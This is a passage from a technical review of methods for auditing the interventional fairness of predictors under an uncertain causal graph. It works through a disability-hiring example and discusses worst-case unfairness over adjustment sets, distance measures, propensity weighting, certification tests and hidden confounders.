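Chikahara proposes splitting the groups that appear in connection marks into single variables, running CLOC again and listing the sets from the new graph. If the problem persists, the analyst repeats the step. This takes at most d rounds, because by then every group has only one member and the ordinary rules for single variables apply. Each round requires new independence tests, but the graph usually stays much smaller than one over all the variables. Splitting can also reveal the direction of edges at A and so shorten the list of candidates.

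For adjustment, however, the parents are always enough, with or without connection marks. Every back-door path enters A from a member of a parent group, and fixing that member blocks the path. Fixing the rest of the parent groups does no harm, because the cluster graph has no cycles, so these groups cannot contain effects of A. In the example, accidents alone block the path from work to disability. Chikahara's path rule does not capture this in some graphs, because it treats a never arc as open whenever the set contains a group from its connection mark, even if the set also contains the middle group.

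The added groups can make a valid set invalid. Chikahara proves that the completed set blocks every back-door path, but a valid set must also exclude the effects of A, and the published algorithm does not check for them. Suppose accidents also reduce savings, savings affect home ownership, and disability reduces exercise. If the analyst has put savings and exercise in one group, the algorithm examines the path from accidents through that group to home ownership, finds a marg arc and adds the group. Adjusting for the group holds exercise fixed, which hides any unfairness that reaches the score through exercise. Stopping at the parent sets avoids this error, and the algorithm then never needs to return "unidentifiable".

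Chikahara tested the full procedure on 20 simulated datasets from a graph that Anand and colleagues had used to illustrate connection marks. It has nine variables in seven groups, and as in the work example, A's parent appears in a connection mark. The table gives the average root mean squared error of the predictions and the average unfairness, measured with the true equations:

| Method | Prediction error | Unfairness |
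|---|---|---|
| Chikahara | 0.320 | 0.025 |
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.435 | 0.026 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.753 | 0.027 |
| All features except A, no penalty | 0.707 | 0.054 |

The first three methods are almost equally fair, with differences well within the variation between datasets. Chikahara's method is more accurate, with an error about a quarter lower than that of Zuo and colleagues' method. Chikahara takes the result as a sign that the algorithm finds valid adjustment sets. But the test did not include a version that adjusted for the parent alone, so it cannot show whether adding groups helped.

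## Measuring unfairness under each set and taking the maximum

Given a list of M candidate adjustment sets, an auditor can measure the unfairness of a fixed predictor in five steps:

1. Choose a distance between distributions of predictions, and a tolerance ε below which a difference is acceptable.
2. Gather records of people who were not in the predictor's training data, with each person's sensitive attribute, features and prediction. The audit does not need the true outcomes.
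3. For each candidate set m, estimate the distribution of predictions under each value of A, adjusting for set m.
4. Compute U_m, the distance between these distributions, and its standard error.
5. Report the smallest and the largest U_m, and the sets that produce them.

The training data are unsuitable because the developer may have tuned the predictor to look fair on those records. Sampling error aside, the largest U_m is the worst-case unfairness. It is at least as large as the true unfairness if the list has coverage, meaning that the list contains a set that is valid in the true graph. The smallest U_m is the unfairness under the graph most favourable to the predictor.

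### The disability example in numbers

Suppose that half of the employer's applicants are disabled (A = 1), and that 80% of non-disabled applicants and 40% of disabled applicants are qualified (Z = 1). The score is c + 0.5Z + αA, where c is a constant and α is a bonus for disability.

If disability affects qualifications (A → Z), no adjustment is needed. Non-disabled applicants score c + 0.5 × 0.8 = c + 0.4 on average, and disabled applicants score c + 0.5 × 0.4 + α = c + 0.2 + α, so the gap is |α − 0.2|.

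If qualifications affect disability (Z → A), the analyst adjusts for Z, so both averages use the share of all applicants who are qualified, which is 60%. The averages are c + 0.3 and c + 0.3 + α, so the gap is |α|.

A score that ignores disability (α = 0) therefore has a gap of 0.2 under the first graph and 0 under the second. With a bonus of 0.2, the gaps are 0 and 0.2. No bonus makes both gaps zero, but α = 0.1 gives the smallest worst-case gap, which is 0.1 under both graphs.

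At α = 0.1, disabled applicants score 0.1 lower because of their disability if A → Z, but 0.1 higher if Z → A. U_m leaves out the sign of the gap, so when A has only two values the auditor should report the signed differences too.

### Choosing the distance

Interventional fairness requires equal distributions, not just equal averages. With α = 0.2 and A → Z, both groups average c + 0.4, but non-disabled applicants score c or c + 0.5, while disabled applicants score c + 0.2 or c + 0.7. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least c + 0.5, it interviews 80% of non-disabled applicants and 40% of disabled ones.

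This difference in interview rates is a difference in probabilities, the measure that Zuo and colleagues use. They call a predictor ε-approximately fair if the probability of each prediction y changes by at most ε when an intervention changes A. This works well for yes-or-no decisions, where it's the same as the difference in means. When a prediction can take many values, small changes can add up. If disability lowers the probability of each of the five best grades by 0.04 and raises that of each of the five worst by 0.04, the predictor passes at ε = 0.04, but the probability of getting one of the five best grades falls by 0.2. For a continuous score, the auditor needs a cut-off or a distance between whole distributions.

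Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is a distance of this second kind. It uses a kernel, a function k(y, y') that is large when two predictions are similar. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−(y − y')² / 2γ²), where the bandwidth γ sets how close two predictions must be to count as similar. If Y₁ and Y₂ are independent draws from one distribution, and Y₃ and Y₄ from the other, then

MMD² = E k(Y₁, Y₂) + E k(Y₃, Y₄) − 2 E k(Y₁, Y₃)

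The first two terms measure how similar predictions are within each distribution, and the last measures how similar they are across the two. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. The table shows all three distances for the employer's score, with a bandwidth of 0.5 for the MMD.

| Bonus α | Graph | Difference in means | Difference in interview rates | MMD |
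|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A → Z | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0 | Z → A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | A → Z | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | Z → A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | A → Z | 0 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | Z → A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.28 |

The conclusion depends on the choice of distance. A bonus of 0.1 halves the worst case if we measure unfairness by the difference in means, but leaves it unchanged if we measure by interview rates, because a bonus that small moves nobody across the cut-off. The best bonus under MMD is about 0.13.

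MMD also has no natural unit, and its value depends on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 5, the 0.35 in the first row would be 0.04. An MMD is therefore hard to compare with a tolerance, and the auditor has to use the same bandwidth for every candidate set and every predictor. Chikahara uses six bandwidths, from half to 16 times a value computed from the data by a common rule of thumb. When a known cut-off decides what happens to people, the difference in probabilities at that cut-off seems the better figure to report. MMD is more useful for checking for differences elsewhere in the distribution.

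Li and colleagues use yet another measure in their experiments, the root mean squared difference between predictions under do(A = a) and do(A = a'). This requires pairing each prediction under one intervention with a prediction under the other, which is possible in a simulation. Because the measures differ, figures from different papers are not comparable. On the OULAD student data, for example, Li and colleagues report an unfairness of 0.024 for their own method, while Chikahara, using MMD and a different causal graph, reports 0.003 for the same method.

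### More than two groups

If A has N values, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs of groups to compare. Chikahara adds up the squared MMDs over all pairs for each candidate set, then takes the maximum over the sets. An identity reduces the computation by replacing the pairwise comparisons with each group's distance to the barycenter, the equal mixture of all the groups' distributions.

To derive it, represent each group's distribution by a vector μ_a, its average after the kernel's feature map, so that the squared MMD between groups a and a' is ‖μ_a − μ_a'‖². Let μ̄ be the average of these vectors over the groups. Writing μ_a − μ_a' as (μ_a − μ̄) − (μ_a' − μ̄) and expanding the square gives

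‖μ_a − μ_a'‖² = ‖μ_a − μ̄‖² + ‖μ_a' − μ̄‖² − 2⟨μ_a − μ̄, μ_a' − μ̄⟩

The last terms add up to zero over all pairs, because the deviations from μ̄ sum to zero. Each of the other two terms adds up to N times the sum of squared distances to μ̄, so

Σ_a Σ_a' ‖μ_a − μ_a'‖² = 2N Σ_a ‖μ_a − μ̄‖²

where the left side counts every pair in both orders. As a check, take three groups with mean scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and use the means themselves as the vectors. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.49, which add up to 0.78, or 1.56 when each pair counts twice. The overall mean is 0.5, so the squared distances to it are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.16. They add up to 0.26, and 2 × 3 × 0.26 is also 1.56.

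The identity fails for unsquared distances. In this example, its left side would be 2.8 and its right side 4.8. Chikahara's main text defines MMD as the unsquared distance, but the proof and the training penalty use the squared distance.

Summing squared distances over the groups before taking the maximum can hide a large gap between two groups. Suppose A has eight values. Under candidate set 1, four groups have a mean score of 0.4 and four have 0.6. Under candidate set 2, six groups have 0.5, one has 0.35 and one has 0.65. The squared distances to the overall mean add up to 0.08 under set 1 and 0.045 under set 2. The maximum therefore comes from set 1, where the largest gap between two groups is 0.2, and does not reflect the gap of 0.3 under set 2.

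An auditor can avoid this by taking the maximum over pairs of groups as well as over sets. This adds little computation with random Fourier features, the approximation Chikahara uses. It replaces the kernel's feature map with 128 cosine functions that have random frequencies and shifts, so each group's distribution becomes an average vector of 128 numbers. Comparing eight groups then takes 28 distances between these vectors, however many people are in the data. Each cosine should be multiplied by √(2/128) to approximate the kernel. The formula in Chikahara's paper omits this factor, which would make squared distances 64 times larger. The omission is harmless in training, where adjusting the penalty's weight can compensate for it, but it matters when an auditor compares the result with a fixed tolerance.

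Admissible features raise the same problem. When they can take several values, Zuo and colleagues suggest penalising the average difference across the values. This average can be small even if the predictor is very unfair to applicants at one level of physical strength.

### Estimating each value with propensity weights

The back-door formula compares groups as if each had the whole population's distribution of the adjustment variables. Propensity weighting does this by giving each person with A = a the weight 1/π_a(z), where π_a(z) is that person's propensity. The weighted average of any function of the predictions then estimates that function's average under do(A = a). The function can be the score itself, an indicator for passing a cut-off, or one of the cosines for the MMD.

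In a sample of 1,000 of the employer's applicants, 200 disabled applicants are qualified and 300 are not. A third of all qualified applicants are disabled, so each qualified disabled applicant gets a weight of 3. Three quarters of unqualified applicants are disabled, so each unqualified disabled applicant gets a weight of 4/3. After weighting, the 200 and 300 people count as 600 and 400, so 60% are qualified, the same share as among all applicants. With the empty adjustment set, the propensity is 0.5 for everyone, so all the weights are equal.

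Weighting is unnecessary if the candidate set contains every input to the model except A. The auditor can then run the model twice on everyone, once with A = 0 and once with A = 1, and compare the results. For the employer's score, adjusting for Z in this way gives exactly α.

A set that predicts A well produces extreme weights. Suppose the data record whether an applicant has received disability benefits, and the learned graph leaves the edge between benefits and disability undirected. Of the 1,000 applicants, 495 disabled and 5 non-disabled people have received benefits. Only 1% of recipients are non-disabled, so those five people get a weight of 100 each and together make up half of the estimate for do(A = 0). If one of them scored 0.5 higher, the estimated average would rise by 0.05. The 500 non-disabled applicants provide only as much information as about 20 equally weighted people,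 by the usual approximation (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). This set's U_m is so noisy that it may well be the largest by chance.

Large weights are also a reason to recheck the graph. Disability leads to benefits rather than the reverse, so using that background knowledge would remove this set from the list.

Chikahara divides the weights by their average, which keeps their total stable, and tests clipping, which lowers the largest weights to a chosen quantile. Clipping at the 95th, 97.5th or 99th percentile made little difference to the accuracy or fairness of the trained predictors. This result only weakly supports clipping in an audit, where the estimate itself matters. Reducing the weight of the five benefit recipients makes the estimate less noisy but undoes part of the adjustment.

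Sometimes a smaller adjustment set is valid and gives a less noisy estimate. Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, note that the parents of the treatment may not be the most efficient variables to adjust for. If a parent of A has no connection with the score except through A, leaving it out introduces no bias. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, calculates how much adjusting for such a parent increases the variance in a linear model with four variables. The variance of the best possible estimate doubles if the parent accounts for as much of the treatment's variation as the treatment's own noise does.

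### Why the estimated maximum is too high

Even without extreme weights, the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose there are 64 candidate sets, the largest number in Chikahara's simulations, and the true U_m is 0.02 for every set. If the estimates are independent and normal with a standard error of 0.01, the largest is on average about 2.34 standard errors too high, or about 0.043, which is more than twice the true worst case. The smallest estimate is usually close to zero, so the reported range would suggest great uncertainty about the graph even though U_m is the same for every set.

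The bias is usually smaller in practice because all the estimates use the same people, so their errors are correlated. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.75, the expected maximum would be about 0.032.

A second bias affects each U_m separately. Distances cannot be negative, so noise makes the estimated unfairness positive on average even when the true unfairness is zero. If two groups have the same true average and the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.01, the expected absolute difference is about 0.008. The squared distance between estimated average vectors, which Chikahara uses, has the same bias, which is worse for candidate sets with very uneven weights.

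The auditor can remove the selection bias by splitting the data, finding the set with the largest U_m in one half and estimating that set's signed difference again in the other. In the example with 64 sets, the second estimate would be 0.02 on average. But noise in the first half may cause the auditor to pick the wrong set, so this method tends to understate the maximum when the true values differ. This makes it unsuitable for certifying that the worst case is small.

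### What an auditor can certify

No finite sample can prove that unfairness is exactly zero, so any certificate has to allow a tolerance ε > 0. How strict each test must be depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the tests must show | Level of each test |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness is at most ε under every set | All M values are below ε | 5% |
| Unfairness exceeds ε under every set | All M values are above ε | 5% |
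| Unfairness exceeds ε under some set | At least one value is above ε | 5% divided by M |

The first two are intersection-union tests, which need no correction for the number of sets. If the first claim is false, at least one set has a U_m above ε. The auditor can issue a false certificate only if that set passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The auditor computes a 95% upper confidence limit for each U_m and checks that the largest is below ε.

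The second claim is that the predictor is unfair whatever the graph, so the lower confidence limit must exceed ε even for the set with the smallest U_m. The third claim does need a correction for multiple testing, because any one of the M tests can support it. With 64 independent tests at the 5% level, and every true value exactly ε, the chance of at least one false positive is 96%.

The employer's score with α = 0.1 can pass the first test at one tolerance and the second at another. With 1,000 applicants, the unadjusted difference in means has a standard error of about 0.014, so if the estimated gap is 0.1, its lower and upper limits are about 0.077 and 0.123. The auditor can compute the gap after adjusting for Z exactly by running the model twice, and it is 0.1. The employer can therefore certify a gap of at most 0.15 whichever way the arrow runs, and a critic can use the same data to prove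 a gap above 0.05.

An auditor who skips the correction may still fail a fair predictor. Suppose again that 64 independent estimates have true values of 0.02 and standard errors of 0.01, and the auditor wants to certify ε = 0.05. Each set has a 91% chance of passing, but the chance that all 64 pass is only 0.3%. With four times as many people, the standard errors halve and the chance that all pass rises above 99.9%. Failure would also be less likely if the estimates were correlated. A long list of candidate sets thus mainly means that the auditor needs more data.

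The same logic applies to confidence intervals for the signed effect. Zhao proves that, for linear models with normal noise, the union of the ordinary 95% intervals for all candidate sets contains the true effect at least 95% of the time, because it includes the interval for the true graph's set. The union's total length is at most the number of distinct sets times a factor that does not grow with the sample size.

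The union can have gaps, and filling them loses information. For the employer's score with α = 0.1, the effect is −0.1 or +0.1. With enough data, the union consists of two short intervals around those values. A single interval covering both would include zero, which neither graph allows, and would stay at least 0.2 long with any amount of data.

Some readers will still want one range from the smallest to the largest effect. *Inference on Union Bounds* (Bei, 2024) develops confidence intervals for such ranges, which combine several separate bounds. These intervals improve on earlier methods in many settings, and in one empirical application they give statistically significant results where the earlier methods do not.

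### When the same data supplied the graph

All these tests treat the list of candidate sets as given. If the auditor learned the graph from the same records, chance patterns in them may have influenced both the list and the estimates. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* calls this "double dipping".

Chang and colleagues simulated data on ten variables, each linked to seven others on average. They ran the PC algorithm, estimated the effect under every graph in the learned class and took the union of the 95% intervals. The union contained the true effect less than 65% of the time at every sample size they tried. Auditing every candidate set from one learned CPDAG is essentially the same procedure, so taking the worst case over a class gives little protection if the class is wrong.

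Picking the single graph that fits best is also unreliable. Zhao studies a version of the employer's problem in which a third variable is known to cause the treatment, but Z could be either a confounder or a mediator. Choosing the graph that better fits the independence tests can reduce the coverage of its 95% interval to 89% or less. Keeping a default graph unless a test rejects it can reduce coverage to 73% or less.

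Zhao also shows that how much choosing the wrong direction matters depends on which link is weak. If the link between A and Z is weak, the error matters little because both graphs imply nearly the same effect. If the link between A and its known cause is weak, the data can barely distinguish the two graphs, but the effects they imply can still differ greatly.

Learning the graph from one half of the data and auditing the predictor on the other half avoids using the same data for both steps. But as Chang and colleagues point out, if the learned graph is wrong, the interval may be valid for something other than the true effect. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (2022) instead adds random noise to the graph search so that the learned graph depends less on chance patterns in the data. Its intervals have a similar limitation, since they cover the effect calculated from the learned graph.

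Chang and colleagues' own method targets the true effect. They run the PC algorithm 50 or 100 times, each time redrawing the test statistics at random around their observed values, and discard any output that is not a valid CPDAG. They then take the union of the intervals from all the remaining graphs. They split the permitted 5% error equally between missing the true graph and errors in the intervals. With a well-chosen threshold for the tests, only about 7% of the runs gave a valid graph, but coverage was close to that of an analyst who knew the true graph. In data on 11 proteins, 100 runs left six graphs and 22 estimates of one protein's effect on another, and the combined interval was still narrow, from 0.84 to 0.94.

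An auditor could adapt this method by listing the candidate sets for every remaining graph and testing U_m for each set at the 2.5% level instead of 5%. The longer list makes a certificate harder to obtain. *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery* offers a way to shorten the list, using a different threshold that removes spurious variation between runs. In simulations, this threshold gave a much smaller collection of graphs and still had good coverage.

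*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a similar method by Wang and colleagues for linear models. The method allots half of the error to a set of plausible causal orderings and half to the effect intervals. It adds zero to the union of intervals if the outcome could come before the treatment, but an audit never needs this step because a prediction comes after all the features.

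These corrections deal with chance errors in learning the graph. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) argues that analysts should allow for other kinds of uncertainty too, since discovery algorithms can be unreliable on real data. For example, PC assumes that there are no unrecorded common causes, so rerunning it a hundred times cannot reveal one.

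## What the maximum guarantees and what breaks the guarantee

The worst-case unfairness is an upper limit on the true unfairness if the list of candidates has coverage and no propensity is zero. The second condition is needed because we must have data on how the predictor treats each kind of person under every value of A. Sampling error in the U_m is a separate problem.

The proof is short. Suppose set m* is valid in the true graph. Adjusting for it then gives the true P(ŷ | do(a)) for every a. U_m* is the distance between those distributions, so it equals the true unfairness U. Since m* is on the list,

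min U_m ≤ U = U_m* ≤ max U_m

The argument does not depend on the predictor or the distance, so the limit also holds for a predictor trained against the maximum.

If the learned class contains the true graph, the list has coverage, because it includes A's parent set from every graph in the class. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) gives the same argument for IDA, which yields bounds on an effect in the limit of large samples. A lemma in Li and colleagues' paper is too strong if read literally, because it equates the true distribution with the back-door formula for every candidate set. For the employer's score without a bonus, the two formulas give gaps of 0.2 and 0, which cannot both be right. The formula for set m is correct in the graphs where set m consists of A's parents.

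### Why no smaller figure is safe

Take any candidate set m and a graph in the class where those variables are A's parents. Build a causal model on this graph by drawing each feature from its observed distribution given its parents there. The graph implies the same independences as the true one, so multiplying these conditional distributions together gives back the observed joint distribution:

Π_v P(v | parents of v in graph m) = P(all features)

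The predictor computes Ŷ from the features as before, so the model generates exactly the data we have, but its true unfairness is U_m. Choosing the set with the largest U_m gives a model that fits everything known and is as unfair as the maximum. If that model is the true one, any smaller certified figure is wrong. For example, if disability affects qualifications, the employer would be wrong to certify a gap of 0.1 for the score without a bonus, and collecting more records of A and Z could not reveal the mistake.

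A figure below the maximum can be safe if the analyst has grounds for stronger assumptions that rule out some graphs, such as assuming linear equations with non-normal noise. The argument also does not cover the impossible parent sets that Chikahara's conditions sometimes allow for grouped variables.

An analyst who skips a parent set because Chikahara's completion algorithm returned "unidentifiable" may be skipping the true one.

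### Extra sets and missing sets

Adding an unnecessary set to the list can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the bound may become looser but not false. Leaving out the only valid set makes the bound false unless another set on the list happens to give a value at least as large as the true unfairness.

Suppose low qualifications lead to disability, but a mistaken test result makes the algorithm direct the edge the other way. The empty set is then the only candidate. A developer who minimises the gap under that set will give disabled applicants a bonus of 0.2, which reduces the reported unfairness to zero. But the true gap is then 0.2 in their favour, and a score with no bonus would have been fair. Training against an incomplete list of candidate sets can therefore create unfairness as well as hide it.

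### How often learned graphs lose the right set

Li and colleagues measured how well their procedure finds adjustment sets in simulated data. They used random graphs with twice as many links as variables, samples of 1,000 and the PC algorithm. Without background knowledge, average precision was 0.438 and average recall was 0.265. Supplying 10% of the true arrows changed neither figure. Supplying 30% raised precision to 0.580 and recall to 0.329, and supplying half raised them to 0.742 and 0.400.

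The paper does not define either measure, and recall could mean at least three things:

- whether the list contains A's true parent set, which would make average recall very close to the rate of coverage
- the share of A's true parents that the procedure finds
- the share of the true class's candidate sets that appear on the learned list

The published standard deviation rules out the first reading. If recall were either 0 or 1 in every dataset, an average of 0.265 would come with a standard deviation of about 0.44, but the reported figure is 0.353. Recall must therefore be strictly between 0 and 1 in at least some datasets. Precision, however, has nearly the largest standard deviation possible for its average (0.489 against a maximum of 0.496), so the procedure's findings in a given dataset were usually almost all right or almost all wrong.

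On the second reading, the procedure found all of A's parents in at most 26.5% of the datasets (ignoring those where A has no parents), because each such dataset adds a full 1 to the total. On the third, the average list lacked almost three quarters of the sets it should have contained. Coverage could still hold in some of these cases, because a list without A's exact parents may contain some other valid set. But both results are too poor to justify assuming coverage after running PC on a sample of this size.

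The improvement with background knowledge is also hard to carry over to real projects. Li and colleagues picked arrows at random from the true graph and imposed them on the learned graph, overriding whatever it showed between the same variables. The extra knowledge therefore corrected errors as well as resolving ambiguity. In real use, their procedure instead stops when background knowledge contradicts the learned graph.

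### Graph error and ambiguity compared

Chikahara trained each method twice on simulated data, once with a learned CPDAG and once with the true one, to separate the effect of errors in the learned graph from the effect of ambiguity. The true CPDAG has no errors, but its undirected edges still leave some causal directions ambiguous. The table shows the average true unfairness of the trained predictors on linear data with three variables per group. Li and colleagues' method used graphs over individual variables.

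| Groups | Li and colleagues, learned | Li and colleagues, true | Chikahara, learned | Chikahara, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.069 | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| 15 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.013 |

With 10 groups, using the true CPDAG removed three quarters of the unfairness for both methods. Ambiguity could account for at most the remaining quarter, which also includes sampling noise and the effect of a penalty that does not force unfairness to zero. On these data, errors in the graph did much more harm than ambiguity within a correct class. This is expected from the proof, since reducing the maximum also reduces the true value if the class is right.

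The true CPDAG also made the results more consistent. With 10 groups, the standard deviation across datasets fell from 0.052 to 0.006 for Li and colleagues' method and to 0.007 for Chikahara's. Prediction error fell from 0.964 to 0.877 for Li and colleagues' method and from 0.660 to 0.582 for Chikahara's, so the greater fairness did not reduce accuracy. Chikahara's improvement with 15 groups, from 0.020 to 0.013, is small compared with the variation between datasets.

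A fourfold increase in unfairness seems worse than the "mild violations" Li and colleagues expect from an inaccurate CPDAG. With learned graphs and 10 groups, their method was no fairer than dropping A from the inputs, which gave 0.062.

Ambiguity in the causal graph can still cause unfairness if a method doesn't allow for it. On denser graphs with 15 groups, Zuo and colleagues' method had an unfairness of 0.108 even with the true CPDAG, compared with 0.012 for both methods that take a maximum. Chikahara attributes the Zuo method's poor results on dense graphs to its assumption that no undirected edge touches A.

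None of these experiments reports how often the true unfairness exceeded the estimated maximum, so they test coverage only indirectly. A direct test would be easy to add to any simulation where the true equations are known.

### Groupings that create cycles

A bad grouping can also produce a wrong graph. Chikahara tested this on linear data by grouping the ends of two arrows in each true graph so that one arrow ran from the first group to the second and the other ran back. The groups therefore formed a cycle, but CLOC had to learn a graph without cycles.

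| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 15 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no penalty | 0.239 | 0.100 | 0.073 |
| All features except A, no penalty | 0.071 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.127 | 0.086 |
| Chikahara | 0.072 | 0.041 | 0.027 |

Chikahara concludes that the method is empirically robust to such groupings, perhaps because the learned graph still captures some true relationships, but the results support a weaker conclusion. The method did about as well as dropping A, which needs no graph, and the differences between the two are well within the variation across datasets. The procedure also forced only one cycle per graph and did not require that cycle to be near A.

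Comparing these figures with the earlier ones for valid groupings would not measure the damage, because the datasets differ too much. With no penalty and 10 groups, unfairness was 0.229 in the earlier experiment and 0.100 in this one. In the settings with 10 and 15 groups, Li and colleagues' method was less fair on average than using every feature with no penalty. The cycles cannot explain this, because the method does not use groups. The results vary widely, but this is the kind of harm the misdirected bonus illustrates.

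### Hidden common causes

Both methods that take a maximum over adjustment sets assume that every common cause of two features is in the data. If a common cause is missing, the result depends on where it acts.

Adjusting for qualifications sometimes still gives the right answer. It does, for example, if childhood poverty explains the whole association between disability and qualifications. The only route from poverty to the score then runs through qualifications, and holding them fixed blocks that route.

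A hidden cause can also make the graph look more certain than it is. Suppose the data also include the distance from an applicant's childhood home to the nearest college, which affects qualifications and is unrelated to poverty. The independences then match those of the earlier graph in which distance and disability both point into qualifications, so PC outputs a graph in which disability causes qualifications and leaves the empty set as the only candidate. A bonus of 0.2 would again look perfectly fair, although it actually creates a gap of 0.2.

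In the worst case, no adjustment set is valid. Suppose disability does lower qualifications, but the employer has not recorded age. Older applicants are more often disabled and have had more time to gain qualifications:

| Half of applicants | Disabled | Qualified if not disabled | Qualified if disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 20% | 76% | 24% |
| Older | 80% | 96% | 44% |

These figures match the employer's data exactly, with half of the applicants disabled and 80% of non-disabled and 40% of disabled applicants qualified. But 86% of applicants would be qualified if an intervention made everyone non-disabled, and 34% if it made everyone disabled. The true gap for the score without a bonus is therefore 0.5 × (0.86 − 0.34) = 0.26, which exceeds the maximum of 0.2 over the two candidate sets.

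### Limiting the strength of a hidden cause

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden causes with a limit on their strength. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) applies it to three effects of a sensitive attribute: a direct effect, an indirect effect through mediators, and a spurious association through confounders. Interventional fairness concerns the first two.

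Let u be the hidden factor, x the recorded confounders and p the probability P(a | x). The model has a parameter Γ of at least 1 and requires

1 / [(1 − Γ)p + Γ] ≤ P(u | x, a) / P(u | x, do(a)) ≤ 1 / [(1 − 1/Γ)p + 1/Γ]

If A has two values, this means that among people with the same x, learning the hidden factor can multiply or divide a person's odds of having A = a by at most Γ. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In the example with age, the odds of disability are 1 overall, 4 among older applicants and 1/4 among younger ones, so Γ is 4.

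Schröder and colleagues break each effect down into quantities that each involve a single intervention. They then replace each quantity that the data do not determine with its largest or smallest possible value. The resulting bounds are sharp, meaning that some model within the limit reaches them.

The same idea bounds the employer's interventional gap if A → Z. With Γ = 4 and p = 0.5, the hidden factor lets us reweight the people in each group by between 0.625 and 2.5, as long as the weights average 1. The gap is largest when the unqualified non-disabled applicants and the qualified disabled applicants all get the lowest weight. This lowers the unqualified share of the non-disabled group from 20% to 12.5% and the qualified share of the disabled group from 40% to 25%. The gap is then 0.5 × (0.875 − 0.25), or about 0.31, above the true value of 0.26. With Γ = 2, the bound would be 0.275.

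The task is simpler for a predictor than for a real-world outcome because the developer knows how the model computes Ŷ from its inputs. Hidden causes can distort only the relationships among the inputs. Schröder and colleagues therefore need only the parameter for the mediators when they train a model to keep its worst-case effects below chosen thresholds.

In one of their simulations, the bounds on the indirect effect ran from −0.25 to −0.14 for an ordinary model, from −0.04 to −0.02 for a model trained as if there were no hidden causes, and from −0.02 to −0.01 for the robust model. The bounds contained the true effects whenever Γ was large enough. The researchers also used a US survey of inmates to predict prison sentences for drug offenders. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the robust model predicted similar sentences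 for both groups. The true effects are unknown in real data, so this result shows how the method behaves but not whether its Γ was large enough.

The method requires knowing which features are confounders and which are mediators, and the employer does not know this. An analyst could compute the bound for each graph in the class and take the largest. For the employer at Γ = 4 this gives 0.31, since a hidden cause adds nothing if Z → A. But this approach is incomplete, because a hidden cause may already have led the search to the wrong class, as in the example with distance to college.

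### Learning a graph that allows for hidden causes

A partial ancestral graph, or PAG, represents all the graphs with the same independences when some common causes may be hidden. Small circles at the ends of its edges mark what the data can't determine. In the example with distance to college, the PAG would show that qualifications do not cause disability, but not whether disability causes qualifications or only shares a cause with them.

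LV-IDA, by Malinsky and Spirtes, extends IDA to this setting. According to *Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling* (2022), it learns a PAG, lists the more specific graphs the PAG represents, looks for an adjustment set in each and returns all the resulting effects. A local version needs only part of the graph and can handle thousands of variables if the links are sparse. The results depend on how accurate the learned PAG is and where the hidden variables are.

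LV-IDA sometimes returns no answer. *Robust causal structure learning with some hidden variables* (2017) excluded such cases when it scored the method. An auditor cannot exclude them, because the true graph may have no valid adjustment set, as happens when age is unrecorded. For such a graph the auditor needs a sensitivity bound or something cruder. The paper also tests an alternative that removes the influence of hidden variables before learning a CPDAG for ordinary IDA.

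Bellot (2023), in *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*, derives bounds directly from a PAG, so they cover an unknown graph and hidden causes together. They build on the natural bounds, which hold whatever the causal structure:

P(a, y) ≤ P(y | do(a)) ≤ P(a, y) + 1 − P(a)

The people who already have A = a would keep their outcomes under the intervention, but anywhere from none to all of the others might have outcome y. In the employer's data, 40% of all applicants are non-disabled and qualified, so between 40% and 90% would be qualified if everyone were non-disabled. If everyone were disabled, the share would be between 20% and 70%. The gap for the score without a bonus is therefore at most 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.35, whichever way the arrow points and whatever the employer failed to record. These bounds cannot prove a predictor unfair, though, because the range of possible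 effects always includes zero when A and the outcome each have two values.

Bellot uses independences in the data to tighten the bounds. With only A and Z, there are none to use, so the employer's limit stays at 0.35. In data on cell proteins, the bounds on the probability that three proteins are all highly active after an intervention on a fourth are 0.11 and 0.31, and the accepted biological network gives 0.19. The bounds ignore sampling error, and some may be wider than necessary. Listing the graphs and bounding the effect in each could give narrower bounds. Bellot shows that many graphs are redundant for this purpose but still judges the approach impractical for more than a handful of variables.

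Fairness researchers have been slow to address hidden variables. Li and colleagues name them as a direction for future work, and Chikahara's 2026 paper still assumes there are none.

### Checks on the list before using the maximum

The first check is that the learned graph is a valid CPDAG or MPDAG. *A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) notes that the IDA function in the R package pcalg returns an error if the graph is invalid. The analyst must then use subject knowledge to correct the graph by hand. If several repairs are plausible, the list should include the candidate sets from all of them.

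The analyst can then relearn the graph on many random subsamples of the data, with different test thresholds, and take the union of the candidate sets. Subsamples drawn without replacement are better than ordinary bootstrap samples, whose duplicated records make independence tests find too many links. It is safe to keep a set that appears in just one run, because extra sets can only loosen the bound. If such a set determines the maximum, the report should also give the maximum without it.

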